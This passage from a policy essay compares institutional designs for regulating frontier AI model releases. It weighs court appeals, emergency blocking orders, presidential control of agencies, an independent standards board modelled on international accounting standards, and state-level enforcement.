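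Court appeals protect companies much better than they protect the public. If an agency blocks a developer's model, the developer can show that it lost money, and can afford lawyers. A person who faces a slightly higher risk because an agency approved a dangerous model usually cannot sue. An official who fears lawsuits therefore has a reason to be lenient, which adds to the imbalance that Stigler described. Legislators could correct this by letting a state attorney general challenge approvals as well as refusals.

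If the government has to win in court before it can block a model, as in Anthropic's draft, a dangerous release can happen before the judge rules. But an official with a grudge can ruin a company in that time if the government can block a model indefinitely. A compromise would let the agency block a release immediately for 14 days, the usual limit on an emergency order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side. To extend the block, the agency would have to publish its reasons and persuade a court. A mistaken or malicious order would then cost the developer two weeks of sales.

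### An independent standard-setter or an agency under the president

Fixed terms used to be the main American protection against political pressure on regulators, but Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that they no longer work. He writes that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. In September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. An AI agency under him could therefore be as strict or lenient as he wished, and could treat each company according to how he felt about its leader.

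Gadinis would instead model AI regulation on accounting standards. The profession's own bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973, and it remained an insiders' group for a quarter of a century. American securities regulators then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. From 2001 its board members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms, and drew their salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. For AI, a similar board would write the requirements, and auditors would check that each laboratory had met them.

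This design would keep both the companies and the president from controlling the standards, and it is much more independent than the planned Standards Authority. It cannot remove political pressure entirely. In October 2008, when European governments threatened to write their own exemption, the accounting board took only days to relax a rule on how banks valued their assets, and it skipped its usual consultation. AI standards would also be harder to write than accounting standards, because researchers agree far less on what makes a model safe than accountants do on what counts as profit.

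Enforcement is the larger difficulty, because a standards board can find that a model has failed, but somebody else has to stop its release. After the 2024 ruling on FINRA, a private body with the power to stop a release would probably need a government supervisor, and since *Slaughter* a federal supervisor would generally answer to the president. An American standard-setter with binding federal power will therefore struggle to be independent of the White House.

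State enforcement would partly address this problem. A president cannot dismiss California's attorney general, and several states could write the same independent standard into their own laws, much as countries adopted the accounting rules. One hostile official would then have less influence, though the Coastal Commission shows that state officials can hold grudges too. Congress would largely remove this option if it overrode state laws on frontier AI, as both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would do. In that case, it should at least require the federal agency to apply the independent board's standard and to justify in writing any decision that departs from it.
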